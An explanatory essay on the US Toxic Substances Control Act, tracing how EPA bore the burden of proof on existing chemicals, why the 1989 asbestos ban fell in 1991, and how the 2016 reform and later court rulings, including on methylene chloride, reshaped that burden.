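# The Toxic Substances Control Act, existing chemicals and the regulator's burden of proof

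## The 1976 law: which chemicals escaped review and what EPA had to prove

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the main United States law on industrial chemicals, such as solvents, dyes, plastics and flame retardants. Congress passed it in 1976, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Those chemicals could stay on the market without review. EPA could restrict one only if it found, after weighing costs, that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban under the Act, and in 2016 Congress rewrote the test that EPA must meet. People now also dispute whether makers of AI systems must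 prove them safe or regulators must prove them dangerous.

### Why Congress acted

By the early 1970s, Americans were hearing almost every month that another chemical caused cancer, according to *Toxic Substances*, a history that Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016) wrote for the EPA Alumni Association. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), widely used in electrical transformers for over 40 years, turned up in fish around the country. In Michigan, someone mistakenly mixed a flame retardant into animal feed, poisoning people and cattle. Nobody had a list of the chemicals that American firms made and used.

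As McLean (2020) recounts in *Three Years After*, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, argued in 1971 that existing laws left a gap. It reasoned that laws on pesticides, drugs and food additives controlled what firms could sell but covered only a small share of potentially toxic substances. Laws on air and water pollution generally applied only after a problem had appeared, and they dealt poorly with exposure by several routes at once. TSCA was meant to fill the gap by covering a chemical's whole life, from manufacture to disposal. It excludes pesticides, tobacco, nuclear material, firearms, food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, most of which fall under other laws.

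### The testing requirement that did not survive

The Council's first draft, circulated in December 1970, would have required companies to show that a new chemical met EPA's test standards before selling it. In *To Test or Not to Test*, the historian Creager (2021) recounts that Department of Commerce lawyers removed this requirement before President Nixon sent the bill to Congress in February 1971. Senator William Spong restored it in a stricter form, which would have required manufacturers to get EPA's authorization before starting production. The House passed a bill without it, and the legislation failed in conference in 1972 and again in the next Congress.

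Both the administration and the chemical industry objected. Russell Train, the Council's chairman, testified for the administration that clearing every new chemical would give EPA a heavy regulatory workload. Some 60,000 chemicals were then on the market, and about 1,000 more were introduced each year. C. Boyd Shaffer, for the Manufacturing Chemists Association, told senators that animal tests could delay a product by three to four years and cost $200,000, and that this would stop smaller companies from innovating.

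Cost was a good argument against animal studies of every chemical, since one round for 60,000 chemicals would have come to $12 billion at Shaffer's price. It was a much weaker argument against cheap screening. By 1975 supporters of the bill could point to the Ames test, which uses bacteria to detect chemicals that damage DNA. A congressional analyst later put the price of such a test at $1,000 to $2,000, so screening all 60,000 chemicals would have cost at most about $120 million.

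A scandal in 1975 revived the bill. Dozens of workers at a Virginia factory had been poisoned by Kepone, a pesticide they made there, although TSCA as passed does not cover pesticides. Industry representatives then worked out the details with Congress. They accepted advance notice of new chemicals in return for lighter reporting duties, and President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1976. Creager reads the law's many procedural hurdles as concessions to the trade association rather than drafting mistakes. That reading has support from O'Reilly, an industry lawyer who helped write the provisions and in 2010 called TSCA "a failed statute", with "such obscure and inconsistent phrases that its supporters were doomed to frustration". But much of the chemical industry also wanted reform by then, so his criticism was less of an admission than it sounds.

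### What the text asked of makers and of EPA

The "burden of proof" that people often say TSCA put on EPA combines three separate questions: who must produce the data, who must justify the decision, and what happens if nobody does either.

The *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) opens by declaring that producing data "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" chemicals. No later section made this a standing duty to test.

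Section 8 required EPA to compile an Inventory of every chemical made or processed in the United States, going back about three years. EPA missed the deadline and published the list in 1979. A company got a substance listed by reporting that it made it. Listing did not depend on hazard, as EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* acknowledges. Chemicals on the Inventory counted as existing, and all others counted as new.

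Lawyers call this grandfathering. EPA could order tests of an existing chemical, demand records about it or ban it, but the Act did not require EPA to review it. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) misdescribes this when it says that existing chemicals "were presumed to be safe" and so escaped any sort of testing. The Act contains no such presumption. Bergeson and Engler, who practice chemicals law for industry, describe grandfathering in *TSCA Chemical Safety* (2026) as coverage without review. They add that many firms mistook it for approval and built supply chains on that mistake for decades.

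Section 5 covered new chemicals. A maker had to notify EPA 90 days before manufacture and describe the chemical's identity, uses, expected volume, byproducts and likely exposures. It also had to submit any test data it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. If EPA found the information insufficient and either thought the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk or expected heavy production and exposure, it could propose an order to limit or prohibit the chemical until it received more data. The maker could block the order by objecting, and EPA then had to ask a court for an injunction. If EPA did not act within the 90 days, which it could extend to 180, manufacture could begin and the chemical was added to the Inventory.

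Section 4 let EPA require new tests, but the agency had to issue a separate rule each time. It had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities with substantial human exposure or release to the environment. The companies paid for the tests, but only after EPA had made these findings.

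Section 6 let EPA restrict existing chemicals, with measures ranging from a warning label to a total ban. If EPA made no rule, the chemical stayed on sale. To make one, EPA had to find "a reasonable basis to conclude" that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. Congress never defined "unreasonable risk", but it required EPA to publish a statement on the chemical's effects, its benefits, the available substitutes and the economic consequences of the rule. EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that protected adequately, a requirement that a court interpreted very strictly in 1991. Before finishing the rule, EPA had to hold a hearing, with cross-examination where facts were in dispute. A court could then set the rule aside if "substantial evidence" did not support it, a stricter standard than the usual test of whether an agency acted arbitrarily.

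### One untested chemical, step by step

Suppose a company had sold a solvent since 1965 and never tested it. The company would report the solvent, and EPA would add it to the Inventory. There would be no studies to hand over, so EPA would learn nothing about the solvent's toxicity.

Suppose an EPA scientist suspects that a solvent is harmful and wants it tested. To order tests under section 4, EPA must either argue that the solvent may present an unreasonable risk, without any toxicity data on the solvent itself, or show that production and exposure are substantial. EPA may not have the production and exposure figures, and it can demand them from the company only through a separate rule under section 8, which can take months or years.

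Even if EPA succeeds in requiring tests, the results take years. GAO's 2013 testimony, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, reported that a test rule can take three to five years to finish and that companies need another two to two and a half years to carry it out, so results arrive five to seven and a half years after EPA starts. If they point to a serious cancer risk, EPA has 180 days, or 270 with an extension, to begin action or declare the risk not unreasonable. The section 6 process starts only then, and EPA must weigh costs and substitutes, hold a hearing and probably defend a lawsuit. The company can sell the solvent throughout, and can go on selling it if EPA gives up at any point.

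The legal scholar Lyndon, whom Creager quotes, slightly overstates the problem in calling this a Catch-22 in which EPA must prove a chemical likely to be harmful before it can require testing. "May present" is a lower standard than likely harm, and EPA could also require testing based on production and exposure, without evidence of toxicity. EPA did face a circular problem, but slow rulemaking and the shortage of exposure data contributed to it as much as the wording of the standard did.

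The law also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals voluntarily. Anyone who obtained information that reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk had to tell EPA immediately, and a bad result in a cheap screening test could lead EPA to order expensive ones. The reporting duty covered only information companies already had, so a company that never looked for risks had nothing to report. EPA still received over 20,000 substantial-risk notices after 1977, by the count of Auer and colleagues.

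### PCBs: the exception Congress wrote itself

Congress reversed this approach for PCBs, which it named in section 6(e) with dates for each restriction. One year after the Act took effect, nobody could make or use PCBs except in totally enclosed equipment. After two years nobody could make them at all, and after two and a half years nobody could process or distribute them.

EPA did not have to prove that PCBs were dangerous or that a ban was the least burdensome choice. The ban applied unless EPA granted an exemption, so a firm that wanted to keep making PCBs had to petition for one. EPA could grant an exemption, for at most a year, only if it found that no unreasonable risk would result and that good-faith efforts had been made to develop a safer substitute.

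The reversal was still only partial. EPA let existing PCBs remain in transformers and other electrical equipment for economic reasons, according to Auer and colleagues, and spent years regulating their use and disposal. This method also required Congress to know which substance to name, and it could hardly know that for tens of thousands of chemicals without data.

### How much testing followed

GAO found that by 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals, about 0.3 percent. It had reviewed roughly 2 percent internally. It had regulated five chemicals or groups of chemicals under section 6, most recently in 1990.

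The 62,000 figure makes the record look somewhat worse than it was, because many listed substances were no longer in use. EPA at one point estimated that only about 15,000 of the 70,000 chemicals then on the Inventory were in commerce. Even so, 200 is little more than 1 percent of 15,000. Data were missing even for the chemicals companies made in the largest amounts. In 1998, EPA checked 2,863 of these for public data on six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behavior. It found data on all six for 7 percent of them and on none for 43 percent.

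EPA looked for ways to avoid section 4 rulemaking. It negotiated voluntary testing agreements until a federal court ruled in 1984 that these could not replace the rulemaking Congress had prescribed. EPA then turned to enforceable consent agreements, which produced tests for about 60 chemicals. In 1998 it began a voluntary program to collect basic data on some 2,800 high-volume chemicals, but companies declined to sponsor about 300 of them. According to GAO, EPA renewed its efforts after 2009 and by 2013 had required tests for 34 more chemicals, with plans for another 23.

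It is debatable how much of this was the law's fault. Industry representatives told GAO that EPA could have used section 8 to collect the data companies already held and then decided which tests to order. EPA replied that issuing two rules in sequence took too long. But EPA was plainly responsible for some of the weakness. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, testimony on the testing program, found that EPA had never set criteria for the level of risk at which test results should lead to regulation, although nothing in the Act prevented it from doing so.

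### The bias against new chemicals

The law treated similar substances differently depending on whether they were new or existing. EPA could restrict a new chemical because it may present an unreasonable risk, and could infer that risk from data on structurally similar chemicals. For an existing chemical, EPA had to find that it presented or would present such a risk. EPA took this to require "conclusive data on that particular chemical", which is more than the law's words "reasonable basis" seem to require.

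New chemicals rarely came with much data either. Only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety tests, so EPA relied on computer models that compare a molecule with similar chemicals that have already been tested. EPA may have to predict over 150 attributes of a single chemical, according to its *About Using Predictive Models and Tools To Assess Chemicals under TSCA*. Still, it acted far more often on new chemicals than on existing ones. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on over 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, about 11 percent, including more than 1,600 that companies withdrew. In 2016, Auer and colleagues put the share of new chemicals that EPA had regulated or sent for testing above 30 percent.

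This could put safer substitutes at a disadvantage. A company introducing one faced a waiting period, possible restrictions and perhaps testing costs, while the older product it would replace faced none of these. EPA warned that buyers might also mistake the lack of restrictions on the older product for a sign that it was safer. The agency tried to reduce the disparity through voluntary agreements that extended the protections for new chemicals to similar existing ones.

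Perfluorinated chemicals, which manufacturers used in nonstick cookware and stain repellents, fell under both the law's rules for existing chemicals and its rules for new ones. Some had been on sale since the 1940s and so entered the Inventory without review. From the late 1990s on, EPA received evidence of harm from two of the best known, PFOS and PFOA. The agency relied on manufacturers to phase them out voluntarily, with a target of 2015 for PFOA, and used its power over significant new uses to keep abandoned uses from returning. Meanwhile, more than 150 proposed replacements went through the review for new chemicals.

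## The 1989 asbestos ban and the 1991 ruling that struck it down

EPA officials saw asbestos as the test case for section 6, the part of TSCA that let EPA restrict existing chemicals. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and manufacturers put it in brakes, insulation, cement pipe and roofing. People who inhale the fibers can develop lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma (a rare and almost always fatal cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen). Doctors had documented these diseases in workers for decades, so EPA had the data it lacked for most existing chemicals.

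### Ten years to a rule

EPA announced in October 1979 that it was considering action on asbestos, and in 1982 ordered companies to report how they used it. An EPA-appointed panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. It proposed a ban in January 1986, held hearings and let industry lawyers cross-examine its staff. It then updated its data and allowed a second round of cross-examination in 1988. By July 1989 the record exceeded 45,000 pages.

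Scientific work took up only part of that decade. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), which draws on EPA's internal files, traces most of the delay to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. After lobbying by the asbestos industry, OMB insisted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, should deal with asbestos instead. OMB also wanted EPA to put a dollar value on each life saved and to calculate costs and benefits separately for about 30 uses of asbestos. The EPA officials in charge objected to pricing lives. OMB gave way only after a congressional investigation.

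The delay weakened EPA's case. In 1984 the agency estimated that its rules would prevent 2,279 deaths. Once the agency accounted for OSHA's new workplace limits, the estimate fell to about 1,000. Several asbestos products then left the market, and by 1989 the figure was 202.

EPA's final rule, *Asbestos* (1989), covered about 94 percent of the asbestos used in the United States and banned it in three stages. Companies had to stop making roofing felt, floor tile, clothing and some cement sheet in August 1990. The ban extended to gaskets and brakes for new vehicles in August 1993, and to replacement brakes, pipe, shingles, coatings and most paper products in August 1996. A company could apply for an exemption if no substitute existed.

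EPA estimated that the rule would prevent 202 cases of cancer, or 148 if it discounted future cases at 3 percent a year. Discounting gives a future cost or benefit less weight than a present one. EPA estimated that the rule would cost $459 million if substitutes became 1 percent cheaper each year, and $807 million if they did not.

### Why a ban needed more than proof of danger

Asbestos companies sued, and in October 1991 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit unanimously vacated most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous. They upheld EPA's decisions to treat all types of asbestos fiber as similarly harmful and to use TSCA instead of leaving the problem to several agencies with narrower authority.

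The court first decided how closely to review EPA's work. EPA argued that TSCA's "substantial evidence" standard was much the same as the usual test of whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. The court disagreed, because Congress had expressly ruled out the usual test for these rules. EPA needed evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate after considering the whole record, including evidence against the agency's position. The court also held that EPA bore a heavier burden when it banned a product than when it merely regulated it.

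That burden came from Section 6's requirement that EPA choose the "least burdensome" adequate restriction. The section listed seven kinds of restriction, and the court read them as ranked by burden, with a total ban as the most burdensome. Before banning a product, EPA had to start with the least burdensome option, work out the costs and benefits of each, and show that nothing short of a ban was adequate. EPA had considered five versions of its ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had mentioned labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating how many lives they would save or at what cost.

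EPA had therefore compared no further regulation only with an end to all asbestos manufacture, and had left out the options in between. This omission mattered for brakes and similar products, where EPA expected its bans to save about 102 lives after discounting. Industry claimed that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure in this area by as much as 90 percent. If they could cut all the exposure behind EPA's estimate by that much, controls alone would save about 92 of those lives, and the remaining 10 would have to justify the extra cost of a ban.

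EPA made a serious argument that workplace controls would miss much of the exposure from repair, wear and disposal, and that contractors seldom followed the rules anyway. The court told EPA to assume reasonable enforcement. That assumption favored workplace controls, since by Rothschild's account nearly two-thirds of exposed workers were in facilities too small for OSHA to inspect. EPA could have accounted for its doubts in a calculation, but it did none for any option less restrictive than the ban.

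The court's ranking of the options from most to least burdensome is less convincing when applied to the whole list. Warning labels came third and a duty to replace or buy back products came seventh, supposedly the lightest position, even though a buyback can cost a company far more than a label.

The court also rejected EPA's argument that it could ban products with no substitute because a company could get an exemption if none appeared in time. The judges said this shifted the burden of proof onto the company, which would have to persuade EPA that it deserved an exemption. Congress had shifted the burden that way for PCBs by naming them in the Act, but it had not done so for asbestos, so EPA had to justify the ban.

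### Substitutes that might also kill

The judges held that EPA had failed to examine whether the products replacing asbestos would be safer. Once a company produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, EPA had to compare its risks with those of asbestos. The agency did not have to find and test every substitute.

Brakes were the most important example. A study that EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers concluded that more research was needed, and one of its authors testified that additional skidding accidents would outweigh any health benefit. EPA replied that the federal highway safety agency would soon regulate non-asbestos brakes, but the court pointed out that regulation might not solve a technical problem.

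The judges thought a ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles looked reasonable, since nearly all of them already had non-asbestos disc brakes, and said they might have upheld it if EPA had properly considered less burdensome options. They were more worried about older cars, whose brake systems were designed for asbestos linings. Rothschild calls the claim that substitute brakes would cause accidents dubious and notes that Europeans already used them. Their use in Europe is good evidence that such brakes could work, but it does not settle how they would perform in American cars designed for asbestos. Nobody had given the court a reliable estimate of the extra deaths they might cause.

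For water and sewer pipe, the likely substitutes were ductile iron and PVC, a plastic made from the carcinogen vinyl chloride. EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. It considered the cancer estimate for iron pipe too high but offered little evidence.

The court was right to object, but its own comparison was poor. It cited an estimate that PVC plants caused up to 20 deaths a year, or 260 over 13 years, and compared this with the roughly three lives that banning asbestos pipe would save. The estimate covered PVC plants in general, and neither EPA nor the court worked out the relevant number, which was the additional deaths from making enough PVC pipe to replace asbestos pipe. The court also acknowledged that strict controls might reduce the 20 deaths to one.

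### How the arithmetic changes the verdict

Dividing the cost of the whole rule by the number of cancers prevented gives about $2.3 million to $5.4 million per life. The court instead looked at each product separately, as OMB had wanted years earlier. The Fifth Circuit used EPA's figures, which give very different results from one product to the next:

| Ban | Lives saved | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life ($ million) |
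|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rule | 148–202 | 459–807 | 2.3–5.4 |
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

EPA never said what value it placed on a life in this rule. Its 1983 guidelines gave a range of $400,000 to $7 million per life, in 1982 dollars, based on the extra wages people receive for dangerous jobs. The cost per life saved for the rule as a whole falls inside that range. The costs for gaskets and paper are near the upper end, and those for pipe and shingles are far above it.

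The average cost per cancer prevented looked low because banning brakes and other friction products provided most of the benefit at relatively low cost. Pipe, shingles and coatings together made up about $198 million of the lower cost estimate, or 43 percent, but only about 8 of the 202 cancers prevented, or 4 percent. Without these three bans, the rule would have cost $261 million and still prevented 194 of the 202 cancers, at about $1.3 million each.

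The court said it was taking EPA's numbers in the most favorable light, without discounting the benefits, yet its figure of three lives saved by the pipe ban was discounted. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (Posner and Masur, 2018) gives the undiscounted figure as 4.38. This reduces the lowest cost per life saved from $43 million to $29 million, which is still far too high for the pipe ban to pass a cost-benefit test.

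The court had a stronger objection to EPA's discounting, which treated each cancer as if it occurred on the day of exposure. Lung cancer generally appears at least 20 years after exposure, and mesothelioma 25 to 30 years after. At 3 percent a year, a death 20 years away counts as 0.55 of a death today, and one 30 years away as 0.41. Applying those delays to EPA's 148 discounted cases leaves between 61 and 82. The whole rule then costs roughly $6 million to $13 million per life saved, which makes a rule that had looked affordable look doubtful. There is still an ethical dispute over whether to discount lives at all, but EPA had chosen to present discounted figures.

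EPA's calculation also covered only the years up to 2000, about four years after the last bans were due to start. EPA then argued that lives saved after that justified the high price of banning asbestos pipe. The court replied that EPA could not choose an arbitrarily short period and then rely on the benefits it had left out. It said that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not be used as a "trump card".

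A longer period would have raised the number of lives saved, but it would not necessarily have lowered the cost per life saved. If people went on paying more for substitute pipe each year, the costs would have grown too, and doubling both the costs and the lives saved leaves the cost per life unchanged. A longer period lowers the cost per life mainly where the costs come early, as when a factory is converted.

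The last dispute was about exposure estimates that EPA adopted after the hearings had closed. Where EPA lacked measurements, it estimated exposure from similar activities. The court held that companies should have had a chance to challenge these estimates. It said the estimates raised the rule's benefits by more than one-third, from 120 lives saved to 168. The 168 figure appears to be a mistake, because the figure in EPA's rule is 148, an increase of 23 percent.

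The court's point was much stronger for gaskets, which account for nearly all of that increase. Without the late estimates, the gasket ban would save 6.7 lives instead of 32, and its cost per life saved would rise from $6–8 million to $31–39 million.

### The bans that survived

The court let EPA ban future uses of asbestos and products that American companies had already stopped making or importing. It later clarified that the second group covered only products already off the market on July 12, 1989, when EPA issued the rule. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists the remaining bans as flooring felt, rollboard, corrugated, commercial and specialty paper, and new uses. These bans kept discontinued products from returning but removed no product that was still being sold. Many people believed that asbestos was either completely banned or not banned at all, and EPA (1999) issued a clarification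 to correct misunderstandings, some of which appeared in the government's own outdated documents.

### The statute, the court or EPA

Most legal scholars have condemned the ruling, arguing that the judges substituted their own views for those of experts and set a standard no agency could meet. The court said a ban could not stand if "any other regulation" would achieve an acceptable level of risk. In a case note that Rothschild quotes, Nakayama (1992) warned that a strict reading would make TSCA largely ineffective, because a company could always propose a slightly narrower rule and claim it would work almost as well.

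Posner and Masur defend the decision. They agree that requiring EPA to find the single best regulation would probably be too demanding, but note that EPA had not estimated the cost of even one alternative to a ban. On their reading, the court identified real errors that any competent judge could find, such as banning products at a cost per life saved far above any value EPA had ever placed on a life.

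Rothschild takes a position between these two. She thinks the court's criticisms of the analysis were largely fair but its language was reckless, especially for chemicals whose harms are harder to count than those of asbestos. She also argues that EPA could have justified the ban if it had counted all the benefits and put a dollar value on them.

Her figures for the final rule support only part of that argument. She values the 202 prevented deaths at about $330 million after discounting, which is less than the rule's lowest cost of $459 million. To close the gap, she adds deaths that EPA left out, especially among the general public. According to EPA's files, the risk for city dwellers was 1 in 100,000, or 1,750 deaths among 175 million people. But some of that risk came from asbestos already in buildings and vehicles, which the ban did not remove, so the total overstates how many deaths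 the ban could prevent. EPA plainly undercounted the benefits, but a full count might not have saved the entire rule and would almost certainly not have saved the ban on shingles.

EPA lost mainly because of its own analysis. The agency included several very expensive bans that would have prevented few cancers, and it ignored less restrictive options even though the statute required it to choose the least burdensome one. A rule limited to brakes for new vehicles would have had a good chance in this court if EPA had also estimated the cost of workplace controls as an alternative. The statute still made a ban harder to justify than necessary, because EPA had to compare it with every less burdensome restriction as well as weigh its costs. The court then read that requirement more broadly than it had to, which affected what EPA did next.

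### EPA's retreat

EPA asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the court refused, and the government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. EPA's general counsel, E. Donald Elliott, thought the judges really wanted some evidence that the agency had considered less drastic measures, and he suggested reissuing the ban. But political appointees showed little interest, and the staff were demoralized. One official who ran the toxics office doubted he could have found anyone willing to work on another section 6 rule.

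Rothschild concludes from such accounts that politics, more than the ruling, stopped EPA from trying again. The two are hard to separate because the ruling caused much of the demoralization. Some of the officials also gave their accounts almost 20 years later and had their own decisions to defend.

The loss probably mattered less for asbestos than it first appears, because the market was already collapsing. American consumption peaked in 1973. It fell from about 240,000 metric tons in 1984 to under 85,000 in 1987, according to government figures that EPA cited, a drop of roughly 65 percent before the ban was final. Linda Fisher, the political appointee in charge of toxic substances after the ruling, recalled that companies were abandoning asbestos "faster than EPA could write a rule". The prospect of a ban may have encouraged them, and so may the thousands of lawsuits that victims were filing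 each year. By one estimate, asbestos exposure at work still kills more than 40,000 Americans a year, but the diseases take so long to appear that many of these deaths must stem from exposure before 1991.

Demand for other chemicals often did not collapse as it had for asbestos. EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that they would most likely not attempt comprehensive bans or restrictions under section 6 again. They believed the ruling required a separate cost-benefit analysis for each use of a chemical, and a chemical could have a hundred or more uses. The agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under section 6 until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

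## The 2016 reform and its first tests in court

Congress amended TSCA in June 2016 with the Lautenberg Act, which had wide support in both parties. Some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the loss of the asbestos ban on the duty to weigh costs. Rothschild recounts that the Democrats' top priority in the negotiations was to remove costs from the finding of unreasonable risk. Industry gained too, because EPA's decisions on a chemical would override many state restrictions on it.

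EPA must now review existing chemicals, but a chemical it has not reached can still stay on sale:

| | 1976 law | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of existing chemicals | Optional | Mandatory, by priority and to deadlines |
| Finding of unreasonable risk | EPA weighs costs | EPA may not consider costs |
| Choice of restriction | The least burdensome that protects adequately | Whatever ends the unreasonable risk, after considering costs |
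| Requiring tests | By rule, after findings on risk or exposure | Also by order, when EPA needs data for a review |
| New chemical, no EPA decision | Production can begin after the review period | Production cannot begin |
| Existing chemical, no EPA decision | Stays on sale | Stays on sale |
| Standard in court | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |

EPA now works in two steps. It first determines whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", in the statutory words that the Second Circuit quoted in *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021). If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to end that risk. EPA considers costs only at this second step, for its own proposal and at least one main alternative.

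A court struck down the 1989 ban on asbestos pipe in 1991, largely because the ban would have cost at least $43 million per life saved. Under the 2016 text, EPA could not consider that cost when deciding whether asbestos pipe posed an unreasonable risk. It could consider the cost when choosing between a ban and another measure that also ended the risk, or when deciding how long to give manufacturers to comply. The cost could not justify leaving the risk in place, except through temporary exemptions for critical uses.

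In 2016, Congress ended the rule that let a company start producing a new chemical if EPA had not acted within 90 days of being notified. EPA must now first decide whether the chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk. If it has too little information to judge, it must restrict the chemical in the meantime. Companies still have no general duty to test a chemical before they notify EPA.

The line between new and existing chemicals therefore matters even more than before. Inhance Technologies had treated plastic containers with fluorine for decades, a process that also creates perfluorinated chemicals. EPA classed this as a significant new use and ordered the company to stop. The Fifth Circuit vacated the orders in *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024) because a process already in use for decades was not a new use. EPA could still act under section 6, but that section would require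 it to make a fuller case.

Test orders are faster than test rules, but EPA must still defend them in court. In 2022, EPA ordered companies to test the chronic toxicity of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, an industrial solvent. The D.C. Circuit vacated the order in July 2024 because EPA had relied partly on material outside the public record, according to ELR's *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). JD Supra reports that the court accepted EPA's use of an order instead of a rule, partly because "the agency is, after all, behind schedule".

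The Act requires EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way and gives it three to three and a half years for each, which comes to about six a year. At that rate, evaluating the roughly 2,800 chemicals that companies made in the largest volumes in the 1990s would take more than 400 years, though many of them may not need a full evaluation. EPA has not kept up even this pace, and by early 2026 it had finished about 20 evaluations. The Inventory now lists more than 86,000 substances, of which about 42,000 are active, meaning that companies have recently reported making or importing them.

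EPA issued more restrictions after the reform. In 2024 it completed five section 6 rules based on the new evaluations, covering chrysotile asbestos, methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. It had regulated only five chemicals or groups under section 6 in the law's first three decades.

### Methylene chloride: one chemical or 53 uses

Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers, degreasers and adhesives. It can cause cancer, and breathing it at high concentrations can cause coma or death. EPA banned it in consumer paint removers in 2019, and the Second Circuit denied every challenge to that ban in *Labor Council*. The judges said a complaint about commercial uses was premature.

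EPA was already evaluating methylene chloride more broadly. In June 2020, during President Trump's first term, it judged 53 uses one by one and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them. In 2022, under President Biden, EPA replaced these separate judgments with a single finding that the chemical as a whole presented an unreasonable risk. EPA said that 52 of the 53 uses, all but distribution, contributed to that risk. It also stopped assuming that workers always wore protective equipment and wore it properly.

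The Act tells EPA to decide whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use". Supporters of a whole-chemical finding stress the first phrase, and industry stresses the second. The New York Attorney General (2025), writing for a group of states, urged the Fifth Circuit to accept the whole-chemical finding. The states had a practical interest because a finding that one use is safe can prevent them from restricting that use.

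The choice between one finding for the whole chemical and a separate finding for each use matters most when a person is exposed to a chemical in several ways. Suppose a worker gets 60 percent of a harmful dose from degreasing metal and another 60 percent from stripping paint. Neither use alone reaches the harmful dose, even though the worker receives 120 percent of it. EPA could add such exposures together and still make a separate finding for each use, but a whole-chemical finding makes the total harder to overlook.

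Industry objects that this approach lets EPA treat harmless uses like dangerous ones. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes the argument made in court that EPA could declare the whole chemical an unreasonable risk because a "substantial amount" of its uses were risky, and then regulate the rest. The objection is sound in principle, but the approach made little difference to the number of methylene chloride uses found unreasonably risky. EPA had already found 47 when it judged uses separately, and the count rose by only five in 2022, probably mostly because EPA changed its assumption about protective equipment.

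The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, looked at nearly 30 uses for which EPA had assumed that workers always wore respirators. It found that this assumption had led EPA to downgrade 74 percent of its risk estimates for those uses.

Suppose the air in a workshop contains 50 parts per million (ppm) of methylene chloride and a respirator cuts exposure 25-fold. A worker who wears one breathes 2 ppm, and a worker who does not breathes 50. If half the workers wear respirators, the average exposure is 26 ppm, but no worker breathes that concentration. EPA would understate the risk to half the workers if it assumed that everyone was protected, and overstate it for the other half if it assumed that nobody was. Labor groups want EPA to leave protective equipment out of the risk finding and consider it only when choosing a restriction. Industry wants EPA to count the protection that workers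 actually have, at least where there is good evidence that they use it.

### Why the methylene chloride rule fell

EPA's May 2024 rule banned 40 of the 53 uses, including all consumer uses. It allowed the other 13 if employers kept exposure below 2 ppm averaged over eight hours and 16 ppm averaged over 15 minutes. OSHA, the workplace regulator, allows 25 ppm and 125 ppm over the same periods, about twelve and eight times as much.

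Two companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, and the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, challenged the rule as too strict. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged it as too weak. By the time the Fifth Circuit heard the case in June 2025, Trump was back in office and EPA had narrowed its defense of the rule. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that the agency had abandoned two of its legal positions three weeks earlier. EPA later told the court that it planned to reconsider both the whole-chemical finding and its treatment of protective equipment. *Judges grill Trump admin over 'blurry' defense of toxics rule* (Borst, 2025) reported that EPA still defended most of the rule and that one judge called it "a very, very, very stringent regulation".

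On September 15, 2026, the court ruled unanimously for industry in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. It rejected the Sierra Club's challenge, vacated the rule and the risk finding it was based on, and sent the matter back to EPA. The judges found "errors of law" and a lack of substantial evidence (quoted in Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*).

EPA's main legal error was making a single risk finding for the whole chemical. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the court read TSCA as requiring a separate judgment on each use. The court also read "to the extent necessary" as a limit on EPA's power, so the agency had to show that each use presented an unreasonable risk serious enough to need the restriction it had chosen. EPA had not adequately explained why its exposure limits had to be so far below OSHA's.

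The court found EPA's evidence insufficient mainly because of how the agency had treated protective equipment. The judges concluded that EPA had assumed workers wore none, and that this conflicted with the agency's past practice and with OSHA's standards. EPA had said only that it did not assume workers always wore equipment, and that some facilities might be using it. But an estimate that does not account for equipment treats every worker as unprotected, and EPA needed evidence to support that assumption.

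Compliance with OSHA's standard does not show that workers are protected at the levels in dispute, because the standard generally requires respirators only when exposure exceeds OSHA's own limits. An employer with 20 ppm in its workplace air can comply without providing respirators, even though its workers breathe ten times the concentration EPA considered acceptable over a working day.

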